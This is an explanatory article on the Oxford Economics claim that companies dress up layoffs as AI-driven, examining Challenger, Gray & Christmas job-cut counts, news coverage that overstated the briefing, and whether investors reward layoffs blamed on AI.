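# The Oxford Economics argument that companies dress up layoffs as AI-driven

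## What Oxford Economics claimed in January 2026

Since 2023 a growing number of large employers have cited artificial intelligence as a reason for cutting jobs. In Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), a research briefing dated January 7, the forecasting firm's economists wrote that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a large scale. They also suspected some employers of using AI to make layoffs look better when the causes were more ordinary, such as weak demand or having hired too many people a few years earlier. News sites soon covered the briefing, several of them in stronger terms than the economists had used, and the press was still citing it in August.

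Oxford Economics began in 1981 as a commercial venture with Oxford University's business college. It is now independent, has more than 450 economists and analysts, and sells forecasts, economic models and research to governments, central banks, financial institutions and businesses. It has over 2,000 clients, according to CECE's *Oxford Economics*, a short profile of the firm. It also runs research programs on AI with companies such as Adobe, SAP, KPMG and PwC. Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, benefit when people believe that AI works and also when people believe that it is not destroying jobs. So it is hard to tell which way the firm's commercial interests would bias its conclusions, if at all.

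The public page for the briefing credits the firm's global macro team and names no individual. Ben May, a director of global macroeconomic research, speaks for it in ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* and NewsNation's *AI isn’t behind most layoffs*. He joined Oxford Economics from Capital Economics in 2014 and has spent much of that career on the Eurozone. May probably had co-authors, since both Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* refer to "authors".

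Anyone can read the summary on that page, which is a paragraph and four bullet points, but the full text requires registration. The summary contains nothing about employers' motives. The passage that made the briefing famous is in the full text, and most people who know it came across it as a sentence or two in a news story.

### Four things an "AI layoff" can be

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer publicly gives AI as a reason, whatever the real cause. There are at least four possible explanations for giving that reason, and much of the confusion about the briefing comes from failing to distinguish them.

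A layoff is a replacement if AI already does the work that the dismissed employees did. NewsNation noted that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, has claimed this for thousands of customer support jobs.

In an anticipatory cut, the employer dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work later. In *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, Lichtenberg (2026) quoted Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli, who advised people to read past the headline of such announcements to the part where the company says only that it expects AI to cover the work. Cappelli said the companies "hadn't done it" and were "just hoping."

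Survey evidence suggests that anticipatory cuts are common. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives and reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* that executives were reducing headcount because of what AI might do in the near future. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate reductions in anticipation of AI and another 21% had made large ones. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports their finding that anticipatory cuts, made or planned, were thirty times as numerous as cuts that followed from AI actually in use. The percentages are shares of executives, not jobs, so a firm that cut ten jobs counts as much as one that cut ten thousand. Still, survey answers do not move a company's share price, so they are somewhat better evidence of what managers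 believed than press releases are.

Budget reallocation means cutting spending on wages to pay for AI, whether or not AI takes over any of the work. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, announced in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". The quotation comes from *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

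The remaining possibility is that the cut has another main cause. Demand may have fallen, or the company may be closing a unit that loses money or reversing over-hiring. Many technology firms over-hired between 2020 and 2022, taking on more staff than later demand justified. An employer that gives AI as the reason for such a cut is AI washing. (People also use the phrase for overstating the AI in a product.) Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, used the phrase for layoffs and cited the briefing in support. In HRD's *AI emerges as most-cited reason for job cuts*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also uses the phrase, separating AI washing from "real displacement" and saying he does not know the proportions.

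| Kind of cut | Is AI a true reason for it? | Does AI do the work afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipatory cut | Yes, as a forecast | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| Budget reallocation | Yes, as an expense | Not necessarily |
| Another main cause | No | No |

One round of layoffs can mix several of these. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, similarly distinguish between layoffs that result from automation and those that free cash for AI investment or undo pandemic-era hiring. An employer that makes an anticipatory cut or reallocates its budget (the middle rows of the table) has not replaced anyone with AI, but it is not lying when it gives AI as the reason.

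### The argument, step by step

The economists' reasoning runs as follows.

1. Employers blame AI for few of their cuts. The numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm (employers pay such firms to help dismissed staff find new work) that counts announced job cuts, meaning planned reductions that employers make public. In the first eleven months of 2025 employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total.
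2. Even that figure is probably too high. Blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring, so employers have a reason to stretch the label.
3. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is not accelerating. If AI were doing the work of large numbers of dismissed staff, the same output would take fewer hours of human labor and the figure would climb faster.
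4. Unemployment among recent graduates, which many commentators had blamed on AI, looks cyclical: it rose most in countries where the whole job market had weakened, and the supply of graduates had grown too.
5. So AI's effect on employment has been limited so far. It could grow quickly if the technology keeps improving and a wide range of firms take it up.

The first of these became outdated soonest. The Irish Times reported that by July 2026, AI had been the most common reason for job cuts in Challenger's data for five months in a row, so it could no longer be treated as a minor one.

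The briefing opened by acknowledging "anecdotal evidence" of job losses to AI in sectors open to automation. It also addressed a finding by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that unemployment had risen more in sectors that reported more use of AI, which is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing people. Oxford Economics argued that budget reallocation could explain this. Sectors with the easiest gains from AI have the most reason to experiment with it, and some of the money for those experiments may come out of wages. AI spending would then rise as headcounts fell, but, in a line from the briefing that ITPro quotes, "this doesn't necessarily mean AI has replaced workers".

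This is a fair warning against reading too much into a correlation, but it is only one possible explanation. The same correlation would appear if AI were replacing workers, or if technology firms had both over-hired more than other firms during the pandemic and adopted AI sooner.

The briefing also addressed how quickly AI might affect jobs, a part of the argument that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covers most fully. Surveys suggested that AI use had leveled off or declined at large US firms, where the economists would expect displacement first. Saving time on one task does not by itself make a company more productive, because work passes through many stages and speeding up one only moves the queue to the next. Firms have to reorganize the whole process, which has historically taken years. Some gains may also cancel out. If AI lets jobseekers send more applications and employers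 screen them faster, the result may be more unsuitable applications and no better hiring. The economists also cited Klarna, the Swedish payments company, whose chief executive planned to reverse some of 700 AI-linked job cuts after customer service got worse.

Oxford Economics' economists were writing for clients who use the firm's forecasts, so whether particular chief executives had been candid about layoffs was a side issue. TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?* quotes their conclusion that there was no "compelling evidence" for a substantial upward adjustment to their near-term forecasts of productivity or unemployment. They treated a sharper shock as a risk to the forecast and left it out of the baseline.

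A little over seven months earlier, the firm had been more inclined to see AI as a cause of job losses. Oxford Economics' *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) reported "signs" that AI was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. In Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025), Matthew Martin, the economist who wrote that briefing, called the graduate figures "some of the first evidence" of AI eliminating such jobs. The firm's two positions differ less than these statements suggest, because even in May 2025 it attributed the problem mainly to a structural shift in technology hiring and strong growth in the supply of labor, with AI as an additional factor. By January it also had newer data, which showed that the graduate unemployment rate had fallen from its March 2025 peak.

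The firm has since kept its January position. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), published on March 19, calls mass unemployment from AI "improbable", while allowing that AI might automate jobs better than earlier technologies did. A companion piece published the same day, Oxford Economics' *AI dystopia isn’t just around the corner* (2026), puts expected productivity gains at around 3% over the next decade. The firm's economists also wrote in March of "plenty of evidence" that AI was already raising productivity by helping people do their jobs better. That is not easy to reconcile with the January argument from flat productivity, unless one adds the January point about bottlenecks, which is that individual workers can speed up well before national output per hour rises.

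### A claim about the economy and a suspicion about motives

The briefing makes one claim about the economy and another about companies' motives. The economists wrote that "firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", and they supported this with counts of job cuts, productivity figures for several countries and a comparison of graduate unemployment across economies. They also wrote "we suspect some firms are trying to dress up layoffs" as good news. The detailed news reports on the briefing include no count of such firms, no named example, and no estimate of how many of the 55,000 cuts were wrongly attributed to AI.

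The briefing's first claim, that AI is not replacing workers, does not establish its second, that companies blaming AI for layoffs are making it up. According to the briefing, employers attributed about 5,000 cuts a month to AI in 2025, while between 1.5 million and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs for all reasons in a typical month. The AI-attributed cuts were therefore roughly 0.3% of those job losses, so few that national productivity and unemployment would have looked much the same whether all of the companies' announcements were true or all were false.

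Even a jump in productivity would not have shown that AI was behind the layoffs, because a company that dismisses people it never needed also raises its output per hour without using AI. The economists explained an earlier burst of US productivity in a related way, saying that firms were making better use of workers they had kept during the pandemic.

Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because people can do a little more with less, but she called the big layoff announcements not "really that credible". On her view, AI affects employment across the economy through jobs that companies never advertise.

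The suspicion rests on a good but limited argument about incentives, which others have made independently. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, told Rogelberg that no chief executive is going to tell shareholders "I'm a really bad CEO" when they can talk about a changing world and a more productive company. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks many employers announced cuts to "impress" investors. Both are inferring from the outside what an executive would want to say, and neither cites a document or an admission from inside a company.

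The incentive to blame AI may also be weaker than it sounds. In the Financial Times' analysis, fewer than half of the announcements were followed by a share-price rise the next day. And some employers don't cite AI even when they could. Amazon attributed 14,000 job cuts in 2025 to bureaucracy, and Atlassian denied that its customer service cuts in the same period were related to AI. If companies sometimes keep quiet about AI, perhaps for the sake of staff or customers, then a count of AI-attributed layoffs misses some AI-driven cuts as well as including false ones. The economists judged overstatement more likely than understatement. That judgment is reasonable, but testing it requires checking at individual companies whether sales were falling, who does the work now, and whether the employer later hired people back.

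### From "some firms" to "corporate fiction"

News coverage stated the claim more strongly than the briefing did. Lichtenberg, writing for Fortune on the day of publication, quoted the suspicion accurately in the body of the article, but the headline called AI layoffs "corporate fiction" that was "masking a darker reality". Fortune added the phrase "corporate fiction" and the outside voices in the article, including Cappelli's. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics* attributes the phrase to the firm and gives the briefing the wrong title, "The A.I. Paradox, How Robots Will Make Work More Human".

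ITPro's headline, that businesses "aren't laying off staff because of AI" and were using it as an excuse, went further than its article. It left out the qualifiers "some" and "suspect". More importantly, it conflicts with the economists' view. They doubted that AI was replacing workers at scale, but they accepted that AI spending might be a cause of lower headcounts in some sectors, in a passage that ITPro quotes further down. A worker who loses a job so that the company can buy AI software has lost it because of AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

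Other outlets overstated the findings in different ways. Greenberg's *Are AI-related Enterprise Layoffs Being Overblown?* summed them up as "it's just the economy". LatestLY, an Indian news site, presented them as findings about the mass technology layoffs of 2025, though the job-cut figures it cited cover US employers in every industry. TechRadar reported no tangible evidence of AI replacing workers, although the firm's public summary begins with job losses that AI may already have caused. Workplace Insight stayed closest to the original, keeping the "may" in the sentence about motives and including the point about budget reallocation.

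The companies that readers now associate with the argument mostly came from the press as well. Klarna is the only company that a detailed account, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, places in the briefing itself. It appears there as a firm that cut jobs for AI and then reconsidered, which is evidence that replacement is harder than it looks. The economists did not accuse Klarna of disguising anything. ITPro itself added Amazon, Atlassian and PwC, and NewsNation added Amazon and Salesforce. Amazon and Atlassian are odd examples of AI washing because both had offered other explanations or denied the link. The layoffs that dominated the debate later in the year were announced after the briefing. Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and Atlassian announced 1,600 in March, so the economists cannot have had either announcement in mind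 when they wrote "some firms" in January.

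## How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Oxford Economics begins by arguing that employers blame AI for few of their cuts, a claim based entirely on the monthly report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The number of cuts attributed to AI in that report has grown a great deal since the briefing came out, but the meaning of that growth depends on what Challenger counts.

### How Challenger builds its count

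Challenger's research department tracks layoffs through public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive. CME Group (2025), an exchange operator that publishes notes on economic data, describes the source as mass-layoff data from state labor departments. (US law requires many larger employers to notify their state before a mass layoff.)

The firm then enters each planned cut under a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 28 categories for the year, including "No Reason Provided", and their figures add up exactly to the annual total of 1,206,374, so no cut appears under two reasons. But companies often give several reasons at once. If an employer blames AI, weak sales and a merger in the same announcement, Challenger has to pick one or divide the cuts among them, and the report gives no rule for doing so.

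The 28 categories do not include over-hiring, which Oxford Economics suspected some companies of hiding. If an employer gave over-hiring as the reason for job cuts, they would presumably be counted under restructuring, cost-cutting or economic conditions. Offshoring roughly corresponds to "Relocation (International)", to which Challenger assigned only 20 job cuts in all of 2025. The low figure shows that American employers rarely give moving work abroad as the reason for job cuts, and it does not measure how much work they moved.

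AI has been a category since 2023. Constantz (2024) reported in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* that the count had reached about 4,600 by February 2024. It already included both cuts where AI had replaced tasks and cuts that freed up money to hire people with AI experience. When the firm published its figures for April 2026, Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, said that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs (quoted in CBS News, 2026).

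Constantz also mentioned Chegg, a homework-help site, and Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, which cut staff after AI products drew away their customers. AI was a real cause of those layoffs, even though it did not take over the dismissed employees' work.

Challenger does not check whether the stated reason is the real one, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out. Checking would be hard, because AI caused a cut only if the employer would have kept those workers without it, and no layoff notice contains that information.

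### The briefing's two comparisons

The briefing used figures for January to November 2025 from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI and 245,086 to market and economic conditions, about four and a half times as many. The cuts attributed to AI were 4.7% of the 1,170,821 total, slightly more than the 4.5% in the briefing, but the difference does not affect the argument. The 4.5% figure is correct for the full year, but Challenger published the full-year numbers on January 8, a day after the briefing's date.

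The share is less stable than the 0.2-point discrepancy suggests, because more than half of the AI-attributed cuts came in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) lists 31,039 for that month. The share for the year was 1.8% at the end of September, so an economist writing in early October could have dismissed AI as a cause of layoffs even more easily.

The total also included an unusual number of government jobs. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce, accounted for 293,753 cuts among federal employees and contractors, which have no bearing on whether companies were replacing staff with AI. Leaving out the government sector raises AI's share only to 6.3%, so the economists were right to call it small, given the figures available in January.

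They also compared the AI-attributed cuts with the 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month, a range close to the government's estimate of layoffs and discharges. The monthly average of AI-attributed cuts in 2025 was about 0.3% of those job losses. In 2026, employers have attributed an average of about 12,900 cuts a month to AI, or between 0.7% and 0.9% of job losses if the same range applies. Even in May, the highest month of the year so far, the share would be under 3%.

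These percentages compare the job cuts that employers plan, which Challenger counts, with the dismissals they actually make, which the government estimates. The government's monthly figure covers dismissals for any reason, including misconduct and the end of seasonal work, but leaves out people who quit or retire. CME Group explains that a planned cut may be the removal of an unfilled post or the withdrawal of an earlier hiring plan, and that a company may carry it out at once, later or never. Some of the planned reductions are early retirement offers. Wharton's Peter Cappelli told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because investors liked them and then did not make. But Challenger's count also leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period.

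Challenger also does not adjust its figures for the season, so *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, had to adjust them before plotting them against the government's series. Announcements can jump while dismissals stay low. New claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, just as Challenger reported a 71% monthly rise in announced cuts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

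The two series differ most in coverage. Challenger's total for 2025 averaged about 100,500 announced cuts a month, or 6% to 7% of the dismissals in the government's estimate. Nobody has published a reason for most of the rest. If AI accounted for the same share of those dismissals as of the announced cuts, it would account for nearly 5% of all dismissals in 2025, rather than 0.3%. If AI-attributed layoffs are mostly ones that large companies announce, the lower figure is closer to the truth. The briefing's conclusion that such losses were "relatively limited" holds in both cases, but the 0.3% is not an estimate of how many dismissals AI caused.

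### The count through November 2026

Oxford Economics' public summary described traditional reasons for layoffs as "far more commonly cited" than AI. Together, those reasons are still cited far more often, but in the first half of 2026 employers attributed more cuts to AI than to any single traditional reason. The June edition of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 101,743 cuts attributed to AI, 82,115 to market and economic conditions and 78,570 to closings.

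By the end of November, employers had attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI. Human Resources Director calculated that this was roughly 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

Much of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92% after the federal reductions of 2025. The table excludes government and adds 2024, a more ordinary year. Challenger attributed 16,989 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined, so the 2024 figure cannot be higher. The last row assumes that no government employer cited AI.

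| January to November | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 722,566 | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Government | 38,161 | 308,091 | 23,794 |
| Outside government | 684,405 | 862,730 | 668,716 |
| AI-attributed | under 17,000 | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Outside government, for other reasons | over 667,000 | 808,036 | 526,323 |

Announced cuts outside government fell by 22% from 2025, about half the headline rate, and were only 2% lower than in 2024. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026) had already noted that the figures through May resembled those of 2024. Employers outside government were therefore announcing about as many cuts as in 2024, but attributing at least eight times as many of them to AI.

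### How a few large plans move the figures

The number of layoffs attributed to AI varied widely from month to month. The table below uses published monthly figures for April, May, June, October and November. The remaining AI figures come from subtracting one running total from another.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
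| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

April, May and November account for 57% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. CME Group (2026) reported the figure for May, when technology companies announced 38,242 cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), published in mid-October, still used the total through July, which had barely increased since. In November, the monthly figure rose to more than 16 times October's.

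The number of layoffs that employers attributed to AI fell over the summer and rose again in November. These swings mostly reflect which large companies happened to publish layoff plans in a given month, rather than changes in how useful AI was to employers.

Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said on November 19 that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030 as it automated more of its supply chain, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). The company also described the cuts as part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs. *Human Resources Director* reported that P&G named AI among its reasons.

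Procter & Gamble's plan is almost certainly in Challenger's November total. Blumenfeld mentions it right after reporting 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the sector's highest month since at least 2012, but she gives no number for Procter & Gamble. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger lists a cut either where the layoff takes place or where the company has its headquarters. A figure above 10,000 for the plan would fit both the sector and Ohio totals.

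It is less clear how many of those jobs were counted as AI-attributed cuts. If all of them were, Procter & Gamble alone accounted for about half or more of November's total. The insurer Allstate also cited AI that month, when insurance companies announced a record 5,711 cuts. Consumer products and insurance companies together announced 22,518 cuts, more than all employers attributed to AI. These two companies could therefore have produced nearly the whole increase from October, but the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

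A plan like this is hard to record in a monthly series. Counting it means converting a range of percentages into a number of jobs, and the top of the range is 50% higher than the bottom. The full number then goes into the month of the announcement, although 12,000 cuts spread evenly from November 2026 to the end of 2030 would come to about 245 a month. Procter & Gamble had also been one of two companies behind a high consumer products figure in August (CME Group, 2026), so any overlap between its plans could inflate the year's total.

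The November jump is best read as evidence about cuts made in anticipation of AI. Andy Challenger noted that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done." Those plans reflect what managers in those industries expect, or want investors to think they expect. Very few of the people affected can have lost their jobs by the time the figure came out.

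### More AI layoffs, or more layoffs called AI layoffs

The rise since 2025 may mean that AI is causing more job cuts, or that employers are giving AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

Between 2024 and 2026, AI-attributed cuts rose by at least 125,000 while cuts outside government for all other reasons fell by at least 141,000, and their sum hardly changed. The totals would look much like this if companies had simply relabeled some of their other layoffs as AI-driven.

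The same pattern would appear if ordinary layoffs had become rarer while AI-driven ones became more common. Low unemployment claims make that quite plausible, as do the figures for technology, the industry that has cited AI most. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November 2026, up 16% from a year earlier, while cuts in the rest of the private sector fell by 31%. Attributing layoffs to AI does not by itself increase their number, so something else led technology companies to cut more while others cut less.

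The layoffs could be due to AI doing the work, the cost of AI, or a slow correction of over-hiring. Andy Challenger blamed the technology industry's 2025 job cuts on both its shift to AI and its over-hiring.

The best evidence for relabeling is how his account of employers has changed. In February 2024 he told Constantz that the AI count was "certainly undercounting" the true number, because any company that mentioned AI got weeks of bad headlines and most preferred to "go under the radar". In mid-2025 he told CFO Dive that some companies still avoided the connection because they "don't want press on it". A year later, in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), he said that naming AI could win over investors while putting off current and prospective staff, and that the messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it".

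During 2025, employers changed how they explained layoffs. In the first half of the year, Challenger attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, but only 75 of them explicitly to AI. Nearly all the others were in a category the firm labels "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and Andy Challenger suspected that some AI cuts were hidden there. By the end of December that category had reached only 20,219, so employers had almost stopped giving that kind of reason after June. Over the same six months, the AI category rose from 75 to 54,836. AI is very unlikely to have eliminated only 75 jobs in the first half of the year and almost 55,000 in the second, so some of the increase must come from employers' choice of words.

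Some relabeling makes Challenger's count more accurate, though. A company that called an AI-driven cut a "technological update" in the spring of 2025 and would call it an AI cut today has become more candid. Oxford Economics is suspicious only of AI washing, where a company with falling sales cites AI when it would once have cited the economy, which makes the count less accurate. Both kinds of relabeling raise the AI figure without AI eliminating any more jobs, and Challenger's totals cannot separate them.

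A fall in the figure would present the same difficulty. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations on AI and jobs take shape, which he said would make AI's effect on employment "more opaque". Employers could then attribute fewer layoffs to AI even as AI took over more work.

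## Whether investors reward layoffs blamed on AI

Oxford Economics suspected that some employers were citing AI because investors like to hear it. This raises the questions of whether investors treat companies better for blaming AI and whether executives believe they do.

### Why a company would rather blame AI

Investors often cannot tell why a company is cutting staff. Future profits will probably be lower if customers are buying less, whereas future costs will be lower if software now does the work. A company with weak demand therefore gains by saying that it has automated, for as long as investors believe it.

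In a hypothetical example, investors value a company at $100 a share before it announces a layoff. They would pay $80 if they knew that demand was weak and $110 if they knew that AI had taken over the work. If they believe every company that cites AI, one with weak demand can get $110 by citing it, $30 more than if it told the truth. Other companies then copy it. Once investors work out that half of the companies citing AI are bluffing, they pay the average of the two values, $95. The share price now falls 5% on the announcement, but a company with weak demand is still better off bluffing, because the truth would have lowered the price to $80. Companies that really have automated lose out, because their shares sell for $95 instead of $110.

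More skepticism shrinks the gain from bluffing without making honesty more profitable. Even if investors assumed that every company citing AI was bluffing, one with weak demand would get $80 whatever it said. Blaming AI becomes a bad idea only if it does the company some other harm, such as angering staff or being proved false. But Jason Schloetzer, a professor at Georgetown's business school, told Quartz that AI gives executives a reason that is "difficult to disprove". He suggested that companies instead say how many of their cuts come from automating specific functions and how many from market conditions. A company that had automated nothing would take a bigger risk by making such a statement, because its former staff could contradict it.

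Real investors know more than the ones in the example because they can see a company's sales, margins and debt. Wertheim and Robinson found in *Market Reactions To Company Layoffs* that how strongly the market reacts depends partly on how far investors had anticipated the news. An AI story should therefore help a company least when its sales are visibly falling. The $110 may also be too high. In Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026), Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School points out that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, the gain cancels out.

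Older research supports the premise that investors respond to the reason for a layoff. *Layoff announcements and employment guarantee announcements* covers 154 firms that announced layoffs in 1993 and 1994. Their shares lost value on average, and lost more when the firm gave a "reactive" reason than when it gave a "proactive" one. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc pooled the results of many studies and also found that layoff announcements lower share prices overall and that the reason for the layoff matters. This evidence suggests that a good reason reduces the fall in share price but does not usually turn it into a gain.

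Wharton's Peter Cappelli said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Layoffs Cost Companies* that research had not shown layoffs to help companies in general, but that there was more support for cuts where a company had overcapacity. A company that hired too many people has overcapacity, so investors who knew this research might prefer over-hiring to AI as an explanation, even though it is more embarrassing for the company.

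### Cappelli's "phantom layoffs"

Cappelli thinks investors have seen through such announcements before. He told Lichtenberg that the market stopped rising in response to "phantom layoffs" "a few decades ago" because investors had noticed that many of the cuts were not happening.

He did not name the research behind this. Fortune repeated the story three days later in Lichtenberg's *Wharton's great contrarian says AI adoption isn't an easy way* (2026) and linked to an International Monetary Fund working paper, Agarwal and Kolev's *Strategic Corporate Layoffs* (2016). The paper's summary discusses when companies announce layoffs but doesn't mention layoffs that never take place. Companies in the S&P 500 often announce layoffs within days of one another, while private companies of similar size do not. Agarwal and Kolev attribute this mainly to chief executives managing their reputations in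 financial markets. According to Cox Today, a magazine from Kolev's business school, companies were more likely to follow a large firm's layoffs with their own if the chief executive was new or received much of their pay in shares. Companies that many analysts covered did not follow the others.

The paper is probably more relevant to AI washing than a study of phantom layoffs would be, because it suggests that concern about investors affects how listed companies present real layoffs. The same comparison between listed and private companies would be a good test of AI washing. If companies blame AI to impress the stock market, listed companies should do it more often than similar private ones.

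The dissertation *Shareholder Value and Workforce Downsizing, 1981-2006* is a closer match to Cappelli's story. It examines the downsizing that more than 700 large US corporations announced and what they then carried out. It may or may not be the work Cappelli had in mind.

Cappelli's account, in which investors applauded layoffs and then lost interest, is doubtful in any case. Farber and Hallock (1999), in *Have Employment Reductions Become Good News for Shareholders*, collected nearly 3,900 announcements by large firms between 1970 and 1997. In a later paper, *The changing relationship between job loss announcements and stock prices* (2008), they describe an average reaction that was negative in the 1970s but less so by the 1990s. Eshghi and Astvansh (2023), in *Stock investors' reaction to layoff announcements*, also found that investors punished layoffs less over time. Investors as a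 group therefore seem to have gone from disliking layoffs to minding them less.

Farber and Hallock also checked whether the change came from companies making more job cuts for efficiency and fewer because of falling demand. The stated reasons, together with industry and other characteristics, explained almost none of it. This suggests that a well-chosen explanation may do little to improve how investors react.

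Some companies' shares did rise after layoffs, though. In the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Investors' Initial Applause, Job Cuts Often Fail to Bolster Stocks*, a columnist complained that investors "almost automatically bid up" the shares of any company that trimmed its workforce. Executives who remember such cases could believe that layoffs raise share prices, even if that was never typical.

In his slides from May 2026, *Why are there so many layoffs at public companies*, Cappelli also tracks how companies' explanations have changed. In 2025 the explanation was over-hiring. Companies then said that AI was cutting jobs, later that it would cut jobs, and finally that they needed the savings to pay for AI. Cappelli rejects all three explanations that involve AI. Against the last, he points out that cutting 10,000 managers saves $2 billion, with upfront costs of $1 billion, while Meta is investing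 $120 billion in AI and has $82 billion in cash. The saving would be less than 2% of the investment.

This is a good argument about the richest companies, but it does not apply to smaller software firms with less cash. Even a rich company may cut jobs to show investors that it is controlling its costs while it spends heavily on AI. AI spending would still be a true reason for such a layoff, even though the layoff was aimed at investors.

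### What happened to share prices

At least four analyses have looked at how shares performed after companies announced layoffs of this kind. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reported the bank's findings. Market Briefs described a count by CNBC, and The Irish Times reprinted the Financial Times' analysis. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, summarized a study he did with colleagues. "Not given" in the table means these accounts omit the detail.

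| Analysis | Sample | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, December 2025 | Companies giving "benign" reasons for recent layoffs, such as automation; number not given | Not given | Average fall of 2% |
| CNBC, May 2026 | 23 S&P 500 companies that tied layoffs to AI | Announcement to May 15, 2026 | 13 lower, by about 25% on average |
| Financial Times, August 2026 | AI-related job cuts over the past year; number not given | Next day, and 30 trading days | Fewer than half rose the next day; almost 10% behind the Nasdaq over 30 days |
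| Ma and colleagues, August 2026 | Hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years | Not given | For layoffs, average return close to zero; negative or near zero in more than half of cases |

None of these analyses found that investors generally reward layoffs blamed on AI. There were exceptions, such as Block, whose shares jumped 17.5%, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. But the analyses are poorly suited to showing whether blaming AI helps a company's share price, because that requires knowing how the same shares would have done if the company had given a different reason.

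Goldman's analysis is the most useful for judging Oxford Economics' suspicion because it compares what companies said with their accounts. Companies that had recently announced layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and weaker profit growth, than others in the same industries. The analysts thought the real motive for the layoffs might be to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability. This pattern would be consistent with AI washing, but also with budget reallocation if the companies were borrowing to build data centers.

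Goldman's category of benign reasons is broader than AI, so the 2% fall is not an estimate for layoffs attributed to AI. Clifford reports that investors punished companies citing restructuring even more harshly. Mentioning automation may therefore have softened investors' reaction, though she does not say by how much.

CNBC's result is weaker than it sounds. If each share were as likely to be down as up, at least 13 of the 23 would be down about a third of the time. The average fall of 25% covers only the shares that fell. An average gain of about 33% across the other ten companies would cancel it out, but Market Briefs gives no figure for them.

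CNBC also tracked Salesforce's shares for about twice as long as Nike's, because Salesforce announced its cuts in September 2025 and Nike in January 2026. Tariffs and the war with Iran were raising costs in the meantime. Nike's shares fell about 35%, but it sells imported shoes, which exposed it to tariffs, and it had cited "automation" in its distribution centers rather than AI. Fiverr, the freelance marketplace whose shares fell the most, by 54%, is not in the S&P 500, so it is not one of the 23. However, the wider market was reaching record highs, so even a share whose price hadn't changed had done badly by comparison.

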